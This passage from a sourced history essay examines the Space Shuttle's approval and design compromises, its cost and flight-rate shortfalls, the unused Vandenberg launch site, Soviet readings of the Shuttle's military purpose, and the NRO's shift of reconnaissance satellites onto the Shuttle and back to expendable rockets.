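Fletcher had privately decided that he could accept less than he had offered, a bay of 14 by 40 feet with 40,000 pounds of lift. Rice pressed for 30,000 pounds. One of Rice's economists, John Sullivan, had calculated that the Titan III was still cheaper than any shuttle, but that it would save only $100 million compared with a shuttle that had a 12-by-40-foot bay and used the Titan's solid boosters.

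Fletcher and Low met Shultz, the director of OMB, in his office on the evening of 3 January 1972. Rice again argued for a smaller design, and Edward David, Nixon's science adviser, wanted to wait several months for better estimates. In his note, the only contemporary account by a participant, Low wrote merely that Shultz agreed with NASA that the full-size Shuttle should go ahead.

Three NASA officials who were not in the room later explained why. Lilly and Willis Shapley said that Shultz had telephoned Morgenstern and was satisfied with what he heard. Lilly added that NASA had made sure in advance that Morgenstern would be ready for such a call. Donlan heard a different account from Fletcher, in which Shultz saw that a 45-foot bay would save little and would rule out missions that the Air Force said it needed, and asked why NASA did not simply take the 60-foot one. The accounts are compatible.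 In Donlan's, the military requirement mattered, but it prevailed partly because the larger bay appeared to cost little more in NASA's figures.

Politics influenced the approval of a Shuttle more than the size of its bay. Fletcher had told the White House in November that an early start would create 8,800 jobs by the end of 1972 and 24,000 by the end of 1973. John Ehrlichman recalled that unemployment in the states that would decide the 1972 election was "a very important consideration" for Nixon. But a smaller Shuttle would have created many of the same jobs. The size owed more to luck in the budget, because the White House had just decided not to spend money it had set aside for new civilian technology, such as high-speed trains.

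Nixon announced the Shuttle on 5 January. When he met Fletcher and Low that day, he asked whether it was a good investment and agreed that it was. He added that the country would have to build it even if it was not.

### Solid boosters

NASA still had to choose between liquid and solid boosters. Its Marshall centre in Alabama, which had developed the Saturn rockets, wanted liquid ones. A crew can shut down a liquid engine if something goes wrong, whereas a solid rocket burns until its fuel is gone, although blowing off its top can cancel the thrust. But Shultz had told NASA to stay within $5.5 billion, and by March 1972 only solid boosters would let it do so.

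| Booster | Developing the booster ($ billions) | Developing the whole Shuttle ($ billions) | Per flight ($ millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid, pressure-fed | 1.40 | 6.21 | 9.3 |
| Liquid, with pumps | 1.08 | 5.88 | 8.6 |
| Solid | 0.35 | 5.15 | 10.4 |

NASA chose the solid boosters, which saved $730 million in development compared with the pumped liquid booster but added $1.8 million to each flight. If interest is ignored, the liquid booster would have repaid its extra development cost after about 400 flights. NASA was then forecasting more than 500, so by its own forecast it chose the booster that would be more expensive overall to stay within the budget limit. The Shuttle flew 135 times, so the solid boosters were the cheaper choice.

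The choice left little of the original argument that the Shuttle would save money on launches. The Flax panel put the average cost of an expendable launch (E) at $12 million. With the cost of a Shuttle flight (S) at $10.4 million, the formula D / (E − S) gives a break-even point of about 3,200 flights. The Shuttle could pay for itself sooner only if it carried several satellites at a time, or if crews saved money by retrieving and repairing them. The panel estimated that retrieval and repair would save about $7.5 billion over 13 years, at 40 flights a year, and considered even that figure generous.

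A smaller Shuttle might have kept a liquid booster within the spending limit. If OMB's 10-by-30-foot version had saved the same $0.8 billion in March as in December, it would have cost about $5.1 billion with pumped boosters and $5.4 billion with pressure-fed ones. In that sense, the payload bay's size and the spending limit together forced NASA to use solid boosters, although either alone might not have. But this calculation combines December and March estimates, and it assumes that OMB, which wanted a small Shuttle because it would be cheaper, would have let NASA keep the savings. Sullivan's 12-by-40-foot version was to use solid boosters anyway.

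### What NASA promised and what it got

Development cost came closest to the plan. The New Republic wrote in the 1980s that it had "ballooned" from $5 billion to $15.5 billion, but American consumer prices more than doubled between 1971 and 1982, so much of that increase may be inflation. Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly, policy researchers at the University of Colorado, concluded in 1992 that the programme was "slightly over budget and severely short in capability". Pielke (2011) repeated that judgement when he published their later, inflation-adjusted totals.

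| | Promise | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | $5.15 billion in early-1970s dollars | Slightly over budget, according to Pielke and Byerly |
| Cost per flight | $10.4 million, or roughly $45 million in 2010 dollars | About $1.2 billion on average, 1982–2010, in 2010 dollars |
| Flights per year | 48 | 9 in 1985; 4.7 on average, 1991–2010 |

The two costs per flight are defined differently, but no plausible change of definition would close the gap between them. NASA's figure was the expected running cost at a high flight rate. Pielke divided all government spending on the programme in those years, including the standing costs of factories, launch crews and improvements, by the number of flights. If he also counts the years of development, the average rises to $1.5 billion.

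Forecasts of the flight rate stayed high long after the first design studies. Williamson writes that in 1975 NASA set its price for a flight at $18 million in that year's dollars by spreading its projected costs over 572 flights between 1980 and 1991. MIT OpenCourseWare notes on space policy cite a 1977 projection of 600 flights in the first eleven years. In 1983 Rockwell, which built the orbiter, still expected demand for 24 flights a year by 1988. A later analysis, quoted in the blog post *The Space Shuttle* (2011), put the break-even point for this design at around 25 flights a year, but NASA never flew more than nine in a year.

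### How far the causes can be separated

The low flight rate explains more of the cost per flight than anything else. Between 1991 and 2010 the Shuttle cost about $1 billion a flight and flew 4.7 times a year, so NASA spent about $4.7 billion a year on it. If the same money had paid for 48 flights a year, each would have cost about $100 million, which is more than twice the $45 million promised but only a tenth of the actual figure. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because every extra flight would have needed a new tank, refilled boosters and more work on the orbiter.

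But the flight rate itself depended partly on how many customers wanted to fly, partly on two long groundings after accidents, and partly on how quickly technicians could prepare an orbiter. Preparation time depended largely on new technology. No American company had built a rocket engine that was both reusable and able to vary its thrust. In tests, turbine blades cracked and nozzles failed, and in December 1978 a fire destroyed an engine. Technicians also had to cut and fit each of the more than 30,000 thermal protection tiles individually. They worked on the tiles around the clock, six days a week, and the first launch slipped from 1978 to 1981. Williamson writes that once the Shuttle was in service, preparation time became the main limit on the flight rate.

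Some of the refurbishment work came from the extra heat protection that the military's long glide and large payload bay required. But NASA wanted a reusable orbiter before the Air Force asked for anything, and any such orbiter would have needed a new heat shield and reusable engines. Nobody has published a breakdown of refurbishment hours showing how many a smaller orbiter with less cross-range would have saved. Williamson says that serving the military raised the Shuttle's operating costs but gives no figure.

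The size comparison of December 1971 suggests that the effect was modest. If the 17 per cent difference between OMB's Shuttle and the full-size one had held in practice, the smaller vehicle would have cost about $860 million a flight in the 1990s and 2000s instead of $1 billion. It would still have cost far more than NASA had promised.

OMB's limit is the cause whose effect on cost is hardest to estimate. It saved money in development and made each flight more expensive, but the alternative was a fully reusable vehicle whose low running costs had never been demonstrated. The planned cost per flight rose by about $6 million between Grumman's first estimate and March 1972, a tiny part of the final cost even after adjusting for inflation. The limit may have added more to NASA's costs indirectly, by leaving it with boosters and an orbiter that took more work between flights than a better-funded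 design would have. But no one built that design, so its actual costs can't be compared with the Shuttle's.

### Was the Shuttle a policy failure?

The best-known critic of the decision is John Logsdon, a space-policy scholar at George Washington University. According to MIT Technology Review, he was already questioning NASA's reasons for building the Shuttle in 1971. In May 1986, four months after the loss of *Challenger*, he argued in *Science* that the Shuttle was a policy failure and blamed the compromises that NASA and the White House had made in 1971 and 1972 to get it approved. Logsdon later wrote that he had amended his conclusions in 2015, "but only slightly".

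Logsdon, in *Was the Space Shuttle a Mistake?* (2011), put more weight on motives. He wrote that Nixon's White House wanted to save aerospace jobs and win an election, and that it was poor policy to make a choice with consequences lasting decades for such short-term reasons. Lambright, a professor of public administration, criticised NASA's part in the deal. In his view, Fletcher got his programme by proposing one that OMB would accept, but in hindsight he "offered too much".

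Defenders of the Shuttle point out that it flew for thirty years and carried most of the International Space Station into orbit. MIT Technology Review calls the repairs to the Hubble telescope "unthinkable" without a vehicle of this kind. The podcast *Was the Space Shuttle a Policy Failure?* asks whether a programme can succeed in practice but fail as policy. The full-size bay mattered to the Shuttle's record because Hubble and the station's main modules were too wide for OMB's Shuttle and probably for Fletcher's compromise.

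This is a strong defence of the vehicle, but it does not answer Logsdon's charge, because Nixon approved the Shuttle to make spaceflight cheap and routine, and it did neither. The station was not an independent benefit either, since NASA designed its modules around the payload bay. Logsdon argues that this link then made the Shuttle difficult to replace. Michael Griffin, NASA's Administrator in 2005, said that by then the consensus was that the Shuttle had been "not the right path" from the beginning.

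Logsdon's explanation is weaker than his verdict. Jobs and the election help to explain why Nixon wanted a Shuttle, but Shultz chose its size after spending many hours on the planning studies, which were wrong about the flight rate by a factor of ten. The forecasts would have been the same without an election. OMB's small Shuttle would have needed the same kind of engines and tiles, and would probably have missed its promised costs nearly as badly. OMB's plan to keep the Titan III in production was the more valuable part of its proposal, because it would have given the country another way to launch its largest satellites when the Shuttle could not fly.

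## The Vandenberg launch site and how Soviet planners read it

The Air Force's largest expense under its bargain with NASA was a Shuttle launch site at Vandenberg, California. The Air Force sent its heaviest satellites into polar orbit, which a rocket could reach safely from Vandenberg but not from Florida.

A review board chose the Shuttle's two launch sites in 1972 after comparing about 140 candidates for a year. Its conditions appear in the House Appropriations Committee's *Space Shuttle Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1979* (1978), the record of a hearing at which NASA, the Pentagon and GAO disagreed over whether the country needed the second site. The boosters had to fall into deep water and the external tank into a remote ocean, and neither the ascent path nor the sonic boom could cross inhabited land. Kennedy Space Center, NASA's base beside Cape Canaveral, met these conditions for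 eastward launches, and Vandenberg met them for polar launches.

William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told the hearing in March 1978 that most of the military programmes due to fly from Vandenberg had the highest national priority. He could not say in public that many of them belonged to the NRO. Without a Shuttle site at Vandenberg, he said, the military would need expendable rockets there indefinitely and would have to develop new ones in the 1980s for its next satellites.

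Perry also described the Defense Department as a minority user of the site, because civilian missions would also use it. That was true only in NASA's forecast of 487 flights over 12 years. About 127 of these would leave from Vandenberg, and about 117 would carry military payloads from either coast. But Spacelab missions made up 41 per cent of the forecast, and few of them flew. The Space Review reports that the NRO would have been the site's main user.

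### GAO's case for using Florida

GAO had doubts about the site before construction began. *Construction of Space Shuttle Facilities at Vandenberg Air Force Base* (1977) reported that in June 1977 the Pentagon had not fully defined what it needed there and was still revising its estimates. The next year, GAO auditors told the hearing that building and running the site would cost $3.8 billion (*The Space Transportation System*, 1978). That August, *A Second Launch Site for the Shuttle?* (1978) called the need for the site "questionable." The estimates from these years look inconsistent mainly because they cover different things.

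| Estimate | Amount | What it covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAO, 1977 | $1.2 billion | Facilities at Vandenberg |
| Defense Department, March 1978 | $877 million | Spending on the site up to fiscal year 1983 |
| GAO, March 1978 | $3.8 billion | Building the site and running it from 1983 to 1992 |
| GAO, August 1978 | About $1 billion | Having the site ready by June 1983 |

GAO proposed launching polar missions from Florida instead. It argued that the most dangerous part of the climb would be over the ocean, so crossing land afterwards would not be a serious problem. It also thought Florida could handle the missions planned for the 1980s, and that NASA could increase the weight the Shuttle could carry from there as satellites grew heavier.

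Perry had already answered much of this in March. A Shuttle flying straight north from Florida would cross the eastern United States and Canada. If it flew out over the Atlantic and then turned inland, its boosters would fall in deep water, but the turn would greatly reduce the payload it could carry. NASA estimated that it could then take about 22,000 pounds to an orbit 150 nautical miles up and tilted 98 degrees to the equator. Leaving out the equipment for retrieving an old satellite might raise that to 25,000 pounds, but that figure would have to include the cradle holding the new satellite. The military's existing rockets could already take 24,300 pounds to the same orbit from Vandenberg, though they could lift HEXAGON's 30,000 pounds only to a lower one. GAO's plan would have moved the military's heaviest satellites to a vehicle that could carry less than the rockets already in use.

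Perry had the better argument about weight, but the two sides were more evenly matched on safety. He pointed out that three of the previous year's 26 launches of conventional rockets had failed, and he did not want to assume that a new vehicle would immediately do better. The Shuttle later failed during launch only once in 135 flights, 73 seconds after lift-off and over the Atlantic. Nobody could have known this in 1978, but it fits GAO's view of where the danger lay.

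The State Department was also worried about the Soviet reaction. A Shuttle launched north from Florida would approach the Soviet Union over the Arctic, much as an American missile would, and its discarded tank would pass over Soviet territory too. Perry thought the Soviet response might be severe if a Shuttle broke up on the way. GAO suggested that Congress find out how serious this concern was. Vance Mitchell, the NRO's historian, later dismissed GAO's reports as amateurish, citing the idea of polar launches from Florida as an example.

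### Fleet size and the second site

GAO had a stronger case on the number of orbiters. NASA and the Pentagon wanted five, at $600 million to $850 million each. At the hearing, NASA presented a simulation of how many flights a year different fleets could make. In the table, the lower number in each pair is for crews working two shifts a day, five days a week, and the higher number is for seven days a week.

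| Orbiters | Flights a year from both sites | Flights a year from Florida alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 53–70 | – |
| 4 | 38–53 | 42–53 |
| 3 | 30–36 | 32–39 |

The second site, at Vandenberg, gave the shuttle access to polar orbit but did not increase the number of flights. With three orbiters, it even slightly reduced the number of flights, probably because NASA expected to need 240 hours to prepare an orbiter at Vandenberg and only 200 in Florida. The case for two sites and the case for a larger fleet therefore supported each other. The Space Review notes that Vandenberg would not have been necessary with only three orbiters. Edward Boland, the congressman who chaired the hearing, said that giving up both the site and the fourth orbiter could save $3 billion to $4 billion.

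NASA replied that flying four or five orbiters from two sites would cost $4 billion to $7 billion less than using a mixture of Shuttles and expendable rockets. It said that two sites remained the cheapest choice even at 300 flights over 12 years, or 25 a year. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, so by NASA's own figures three orbiters could easily have flown every mission. GAO had also allowed for a fourth in case NASA lost one in an accident, as it did in 1986.

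President Carter followed his budget office's advice to settle on four orbiters, and he kept the Vandenberg launch site. In 1979 NASA planned 488 flights over 12 years, 135 of them from Vandenberg.

### Building SLC-6

The Air Force already had an unfinished launch pad at Vandenberg, Space Launch Complex 6 (SLC-6). It had begun building the complex in the 1960s for the Manned Orbiting Laboratory and its Titan III-M rocket, and mothballed it after Nixon cancelled the laboratory. It planned to start converting the complex for the Shuttle in April 1979 and to open it in June 1983. Besides the pad, the Shuttle needed a runway, a control centre, and equipment to lift orbiters on and off the Boeing 747 that would carry them between the coasts. The site also had to store several external tanks, which came from Louisiana by sea, because planners feared that an enemy might close the Panama Canal,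 according to The Space Review.

In Florida, crews assembled the Shuttle inside a building, then carried it upright to the pad. At SLC-6 they were to assemble it on the pad itself, sheltered by structures that would roll away before launch. The Air Force brought in the test orbiter *Enterprise* to check that everything fitted.

The Shuttle could carry less on a polar launch, and no pad design could change that. It was also heavier than NASA had planned, so it would have fallen well short of 40,000 pounds of payload from Vandenberg. To recover some of the loss, NASA developed booster casings made of carbon fibre and resin instead of steel, but they never flew. Lockheed had calculated in 1969 that a different booster would gain 0.15 pounds of payload for each pound removed. At that rate, engineers would have to remove more than 33,000 pounds to gain 5,000 pounds of payload.

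Hydrogen caused a more dangerous problem. Unlike the Titan III-M, the Shuttle burned hydrogen in its main engines, which released some of it unburned when they started and stopped. At SLC-6 their exhaust passed through an enclosed duct, where hydrogen could collect and explode under the vehicle if the engines shut down before lift-off. Engineers planned to fill the duct with steam, but the site closed before they could try this in a real launch.

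The first flight from SLC-6, mission 62-A, was due in mid-1986, three years later than planned in 1978. Robert Crippen was to command *Discovery*. He had trained for the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, the program for which the Air Force had originally built the pad. His crew included Edward Aldridge, a senior Air Force official who also secretly ran the NRO. The main cargo was Teal Ruby, an experimental military satellite that Perry had expected to fly within the Shuttle's first year of service. The loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 stopped all Shuttle flights, and 62-A never flew.

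### Closing the site

The site was expensive to use. The Air Force estimated that four launches a year from Vandenberg would cost $416.6 million in fiscal year 1989, according to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1986). That is $104 million a launch, more than three times the inflation-adjusted cost NASA had promised in 1972 for an entire Shuttle flight.

The Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Port’s ‘Mothballing’ Costs Analyzed* reported GAO's finding that fully shutting down the Vandenberg shuttle site would cost only 10 per cent less than keeping a caretaker staff ready to resume work, and would delay the first launch by 30 months. Two California politicians, Senator Pete Wilson and Representative Robert Lagomarsino, took this as a reason to keep the site ready for a launch in 1992.

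The Air Force had little money for the site and no launch date, so it shut most of the site down. By August 1988 it had almost finished the shutdown and had made no detailed plan for reopening, although reopening would cost more every year, according to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1988). GAO (1988) recommended that the Pentagon draw up a schedule if it meant to keep the site for the Shuttle. GAO later closed the recommendation without action because it considered keeping the site for the Shuttle "an unlikely event". The Air Force formally ended the Shuttle project at Vandenberg in December 1989 without having launched a Shuttle there.

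Popular accounts usually put the site's final cost at $3 billion to $4 billion. That range is hard to compare with 1970s estimates because GAO's $3.8 billion figure included ten years of operations that never happened.

Small Athena rockets flew from the pad in the 1990s. Delta IV rockets followed from 2006 to 2022, mostly carrying NRO satellites. SpaceX leased it in 2023, and in October 2025 the Air Force approved the company's plan to rebuild it for Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy.

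### A Soviet reading of the Shuttle

The prospect of Shuttle launches from California alarmed some Soviet analysts, although Perry had worried about the Soviet reaction to launches from Florida. A Shuttle flying south from Vandenberg would pass Antarctica and reach the Soviet Union from the south, while most Soviet warning radars faced north.

The best-documented Soviet assessment is a 1976 study by Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, mathematicians who worked on spacecraft trajectories at the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. Mstislav Keldysh headed the institute, which is now named after him. The Russian researcher Pavel Shubin found the study in an archive and published it, and The Space Review's *Target Moscow* describes the study's argument in detail.

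The two men began with the Shuttle's weak economics. The orbiter made up about two-thirds of the mass that the Shuttle took to orbit, so an expendable rocket of the same size could carry about three times as much payload. The orbiter was also too heavy to manoeuvre well in orbit, where it could change its speed by no more than 190 metres per second. An upper stage of the same mass could manage more than two kilometres per second. The two men were right to doubt the Shuttle's savings, and they even understated the problem, because they took the orbiter's mass as 68 tonnes when it was about 100.

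Soviet planners then looked for advantages the Shuttle had over a capsule on a rocket, and found only its longer glide. The Shuttle's cross-range was 1,100 nautical miles, against roughly 110 to 270 for a capsule, so only the Shuttle could return to Vandenberg after one orbit. The planners knew this would help in an emergency, but the Air Force, not NASA, had demanded the long glide, so they concluded that safety was not the main reason for it.

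The payload figures seemed to confirm this. The orbiter could land with 14.5 tonnes (32,000 pounds) in its bay, the same weight it could carry from Vandenberg to an orbit tilted 104 degrees. The paper concluded that the Shuttle's capacity had been chosen for military flights from California, and that its ability to carry more from Florida was accidental.

Much of this was right, since the cross-range and lift requirements did come from military plans for polar flights. But the paper was wrong about why the military wanted them. It relied on an inaccurate translation of an American report, which described the Pentagon as the Shuttle's main future user instead of an important one, and it treated NASA's civilian missions as a "good cover".

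Soviet planners expected the Shuttle to spend most of its time on one-orbit reconnaissance patrols, but thought that in a war it might bomb Moscow. In their scenario, the orbiter enters the atmosphere at 110 kilometres, about 17 minutes after firing its engines to leave orbit. Four minutes later, at 67 kilometres, it releases a nuclear bomb, which hits the city after another three or four minutes. The orbiter then pulls up, fires its engines to climb back out of the atmosphere, and glides home to California.

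The plan would not have worked. The payload bay doors were on top of the orbiter, and crews could not open them during re-entry. The climb would have needed about 200 metres per second of velocity change, slightly more than the orbiter had by the paper's own estimate. An intercontinental missile would also have reached Moscow in half the time, though the paper treated surprise as more important than speed.

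As further evidence, they cited NASA's reference missions 3A and 3B, which they had read about in a magazine, and claimed that 3A would fly over Moscow. In fact, a Shuttle launched from Vandenberg at 104 degrees would first have come north over Czechoslovakia and East Germany, just west of the Soviet border. According to The Space Review, the missions' planners designed both to avoid the Soviet Union.

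### The decision to build Buran

The dates show that this study did not prompt the Soviet decision to build Buran, a shuttle much like the American one, although many accounts say it did. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved Buran in a decree of 17 February 1976. The institute printed an early version of the study nine days later, and Keldysh signed it on 24 March, according to The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*. Day's *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* notes that the historian Bart Hendrickx had already pointed out the problem in a 2007 book.

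The claim that the study led to Buran comes from later recollections. Boris Gubanov, Buran's chief designer, wrote in 1998 that Keldysh had reported its findings to the Central Committee and that Leonid Brezhnev then ordered countermeasures. But Gubanov took up that post only in 1982. Sikharulidze repeated the story in his 2017 memoirs. Emil Popov, who attended many of the meetings that led to the decision, said in 2005 that the study played no part in it. Popov was also relying on memory, but his account fits the documents.

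Keldysh could have heard the argument before February and passed it on, but Sikharulidze's memoirs make that unlikely. He recalled that Keldysh came unwillingly to a briefing, apparently in late March, and became convinced only as it went on. The study may still have strengthened the leadership's commitment to a project it had just approved. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who led the design of Buran's airframe, called the study "nonsense".

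The decree shows that the motive was military. The first purpose it gives for Buran is to counter a likely enemy's military use of space, though it does not name the American Shuttle. It also assigned the Ministry of Defence to set Buran's specifications. Buran had to lift 30 tonnes and bring back 20, while the American Shuttle could lift 29.5 and bring back 14.5.

It is harder to say what had convinced the Soviet leadership by then. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the country's leading space research institute, said in 1995 that the scale of NASA's plans had struck his staff. American rockets were putting less than 150 tonnes a year into orbit, but NASA planned 60 Shuttle flights a year, which would carry up 1,770 tonnes and bring back 820. His institute found that the Shuttle would save no money, and concluded that the Shuttle's real purpose was to test laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit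 and bring them back to Earth for improvement. Mozzhorin's account is also a recollection, and it is unclear whether his institute did this work before the decree.

His figure of 1,770 tonnes is 60 flights multiplied by the Shuttle's maximum load. Like the White House budget staff, Soviet analysts did not believe the savings NASA drew from such forecasts, but the Soviets assumed the Americans had a better, secret reason for building the Shuttle.

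The whole programme therefore probably mattered more to Soviet planners than any one military feature. Vandenberg and the long glide were central to the bombing theory, but that theory reached Keldysh only after the decree. Mozzhorin's argument rested on the flight rate and the weight the Shuttle could carry up and down, and the Pentagon had said publicly that it would be a major customer. Cathleen Lewis, a curator at the Smithsonian, told National Geographic that Soviet analysts expected the Shuttle to capture or destroy satellites. A Shuttle launched from Florida could also have been used to attempt that. With less cross-range and no California site, the Shuttle would still have raised most of these suspicions. A smaller Shuttle might have raised fewer, and the Air Force was partly responsible for its size.

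Many Soviet engineers did not want to copy the Shuttle. In June 1974 six institutes, including Mozzhorin's, concluded that a similar vehicle made little economic sense for the Soviet Union, and RussianSpaceWeb describes scepticism in the industry when the government decided to go ahead. Buran's designers still gave it a cross-range of up to 2,000 kilometres, or about 1,080 nautical miles. They wanted a crew to be able to reach Soviet territory from more orbits, and to land in an emergency after a single orbit. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze had discounted the need for a single-orbit emergency landing when they assessed the American Shuttle. Buran flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, and the programme ended in 1992.

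## How military satellites moved onto the Shuttle and off again

On 20 March 1975, four years after Robert Seamans told the Senate to expect nearly all military payloads on the Shuttle, NRO director James Plummer signed the policy that historians call "fly-before-buy". The NRO would plan for the Shuttle but wait to see how it performed before depending on it. Plummer left the details to the heads of the office's Air Force, CIA and Navy branches and, as The Space Review points out, gave them no deadlines.

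The Space Review's *Back in black* quotes a March 1981 NRO plan which says that, before 1978, the office's policy was not to begin final design or manufacture of any satellite that needed the Shuttle until the Shuttle had been proven in orbit. Satellites take years to build, so a Shuttle that entered service in 1978 or 1979 would not have carried its first NRO satellite until 1984 or 1985. NASA's promised savings depended on moving every payload to the Shuttle, and this policy would have kept one of its most important customers away for about six years.

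Charles Cook, then the NRO's acting director, went further in July 1976. He wrote that the Shuttle would remain vulnerable even after its flights had eased doubts about its reliability. In a crisis, an enemy might disable the Shuttle just when the country needed new satellites quickly. He wanted the NRO to consider keeping backup rockets even after it had moved all its satellites to the Shuttle. That October, according to The Space Review, George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, raised concerns with the Office of Management and Budget about cost and the Shuttle's chances of surviving an attack. NASA began to study flying the Shuttle without a crew. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, replied to Bush that nobody could tell in 1976 whether the NRO would still need other rockets in 1985, and that the decision could wait.

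In January 1977, Cook ruled that no satellite could be designed to fly only on the Shuttle until the vehicle had proved reliable. He also called for new satellites to be modular. Engineers would start with a version light enough for an expendable rocket and add heavier equipment once they could trust the Shuttle to lift it. The NRO could then benefit from the Shuttle's extra lift and still have a way to launch satellites if the Shuttle failed.

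### The price of keeping a backup

The papers that the NRO released in March 2026 show that it was curious about the Shuttle as well as cautious. A July 1976 report mentions an early idea for hiding small reconnaissance packages on ordinary Shuttle flights. Technicians without security clearances would have maintained the orbiter, and foreign astronauts would have flown on it. The Space Review guesses that the packages would have picked up signals from radars tracking the orbiter, and finds no evidence that the NRO pursued the idea. NRO planners were also considering larger telescopes. The payload bay could have held a mirror about four metres across, compared with 2.4 metres on the KENNEN (also spelled Kennan) satellite.

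The move was expensive even before the Shuttle flew. Bush told Congress in 1976 that it would cost the NRO about $250 million. By November 1977 the House Appropriations Committee, in a top-secret report, was citing an NRO projection of $467.1 million for 1975 to 1982. Of that, $266.9 million was for backup rockets and $200.2 million was for redesigning satellites, protecting secrets and everything else. The backups could explain the whole increase over Bush's figure, but it is unclear whether his estimate included any.

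The NRO also had little to gain from cheaper launches. A 1978 Pentagon paper indicates that its budget did not include the cost of launching its satellites on Air Force rockets, but NASA intended to charge it for Shuttle flights. A cheaper launch would have saved the government money but added a new expense to the NRO's budget.

### Hans Mark and the 1978 policy

Hans Mark, a physicist who had run NASA's Ames research centre, took over the NRO in August 1977. He considered the Shuttle the most capable launcher the country was building. He also wanted astronauts to check satellites before releasing them and to repair them later. Few people in the military agreed. Mark recalled that the officers who wanted to use the Shuttle "were basically not promoted in the end". His main opponent inside the NRO was Jimmie Hill, the head of its staff, and the two men usually compromised.

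The CIA's signals-intelligence satellite, which the NRO had reserved for the Shuttle by early 1978, was an exception to fly-before-buy. President Carter was negotiating the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union and would have to persuade the Senate that the United States could detect cheating. Mark used this need to win money for new satellites. Once the NRO had built a satellite that only the Shuttle could carry, the agency could not leave the Shuttle without losing the use of that satellite.

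Carter turned the exception into general policy in May 1978, when he signed a space directive requiring agencies to make the fullest use of the Shuttle. Only satellites that entered final design before 1980 would still need a backup rocket. David summarises the timetable that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent Carter in June. Military payloads would begin to move to the Shuttle in Florida in 1981 and in California in 1983. By 1985 all of them would fly on the Shuttle, and the use of backup rockets would end.

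Vance Mitchell, the NRO's historian, defends Mark by arguing that he was carrying out the President's policy. The dates only partly support this, because the NRO had chosen its Shuttle-only satellite before Carter signed the directive. Mark said that he had to force the military to accept the Shuttle. But he could not have ended Titan production without Carter, Brown and Congress, who had their own reasons. In late 1977 Brown had defended the Shuttle against budget cuts by arguing that national security required it. It would have been awkward for him to argue next that the most important satellites should stay on other rockets.

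Edward Aldridge, who ran the NRO in the 1980s, called the policy a tragic mistake. In *Assured Access*, an essay on the dispute that followed, he writes that officials had told Carter to expect 55 flights a year at about a third of the cost of comparable expendable rockets, with only seven days of work on each orbiter between flights. He also writes, based on his own conversations with congressional staff, that Congress threatened to reject any new military satellite that could fly on another launch vehicle.

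NASA's prices gave designers another reason to abandon the Titan. The agency charged by the length of payload bay a satellite occupied, regardless of its width. A cylinder 10 feet wide and 40 feet long holds about as much as one 15 feet wide and 18 feet long, so a designer could cut the chargeable length by more than half by making a satellite too wide for existing rockets. Aldridge (2009), in *NASA Headquarters Oral History Project*, recalled that military satellites became "short and fat". Engineers had to redesign them anyway, because the Shuttle exposed its cargo to different vibration and noise.

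Mark's enthusiasm also led to plans that were never carried out. Congress cancelled one of them, DAMON, under which the Shuttle would have carried a modified HEXAGON camera on two or three reconnaissance flights a year. The NRO also planned to retrieve one satellite and repair another each year, starting in about 1985.

### What secret missions required of NASA

NASA had built its reputation on doing things in public, but for military missions it had to keep the cargo secret from reporters, foreign governments and many of its own staff.

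The first problem was Mission Control in Houston, where hundreds of people could follow a flight. In January 1977 a joint committee recommended separate military facilities there, at a cost of $215 million over 12 years. Alan Lovelace, NASA's deputy administrator, suggested that the military take over the existing control room and simulator for its own flights. This could be done at most four times a year, and the military expected to outgrow it by 1983.

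The agencies settled on an arrangement they called "controlled mode", in which military controllers would monitor the payload from a secure floor of the building while NASA flew the orbiter. Contractors sealed off parts of the centre and shielded equipment so that nobody could pick up its electronic signals. For the longer term, the Air Force planned its own Shuttle control centre near Colorado Springs.

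At first, planners intended to tell only the payload specialists what was in the bay, which would have left the commander and pilot responsible for a cargo they knew nothing about. They later gave whole crews the necessary clearances. In January 1979 Mark set up the Manned Spaceflight Engineers, a group of military specialists who trained to accompany secret payloads.

In February 1980, while NASA depended on the Pentagon to help rescue the late and over-budget Shuttle, the two agencies signed a new agreement on running it. The agreement gave military missions priority, so the Pentagon could push a civilian or commercial satellite off a flight. It also gave an Air Force director authority over the vehicle and the safety of its crew on some missions. Peter Hays, in *NASA and External Relations*, calls this remarkable, because the Air Force had not paid to develop the Shuttle. Later that year,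 however, Brown persuaded Carter to take an extra $1 billion for the programme from the Air Force's budget.

The total cost of the military's preparations is uncertain. In 1981 a Pentagon official estimated that all the military's Shuttle activities would cost about $3 billion up to 1986. In 1983 the Pentagon put its share at $15.2 billion up to 1988, or 30 per cent of the Shuttle programme. The two extra years covered cannot explain such a large difference, so the second figure must have included much more. By then Congress was pressing the military to pay more towards the Shuttle, which gave the Pentagon a reason to report a high figure.

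### Aldridge orders another rocket

Aldridge became Under Secretary of the Air Force and director of the NRO in 1981, the year *Columbia* first flew. Within two years, he could see that preparing an orbiter took about 60 days instead of the seven NASA had promised, and more than 6,000 people, nearly four times as many as planned. Only two of the four orbiters, *Discovery* and *Atlantis*, could carry all the military's payloads.

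He also saw a problem with the military's priority. The Pentagon needed 12 flights a year, and he thought the whole fleet might manage only 12 to 18. If the military used its priority, it would drive away most other customers and then have to pay nearly all the Shuttle's fixed costs, but if it did not, its satellites would have to wait.

In an internal memo in February 1983, NASA's deputy administrator admitted that during the 1970s the agency had "inflated the mission model far beyond any realistic limits" to make each flight look cheaper. He added that the forecast behind NASA's agreement with the Pentagon had served only to bring the Shuttle's price below that of expendable rockets. Aldridge quotes the memo without naming its author, but it was apparently Hans Mark, who held the post at the time and had earlier pushed the NRO to use the Shuttle.

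In March 1983 the Air Force told Congress that it would end Titan production if the sixth Shuttle flight succeeded. The flight succeeded, but Aldridge changed his mind over the summer. In December he told Air Force commanders to plan for a new expendable rocket that could carry a Shuttle-sized, 10,000-pound satellite towards geosynchronous orbit. Caspar Weinberger, by then Secretary of Defense, wrote to President Reagan in January 1984 that relying on the Shuttle alone was a "serious mistake". In February the Pentagon made the new rocket official policy. Each year the military would fly eight to ten Shuttle missions and launch two of the new rockets.

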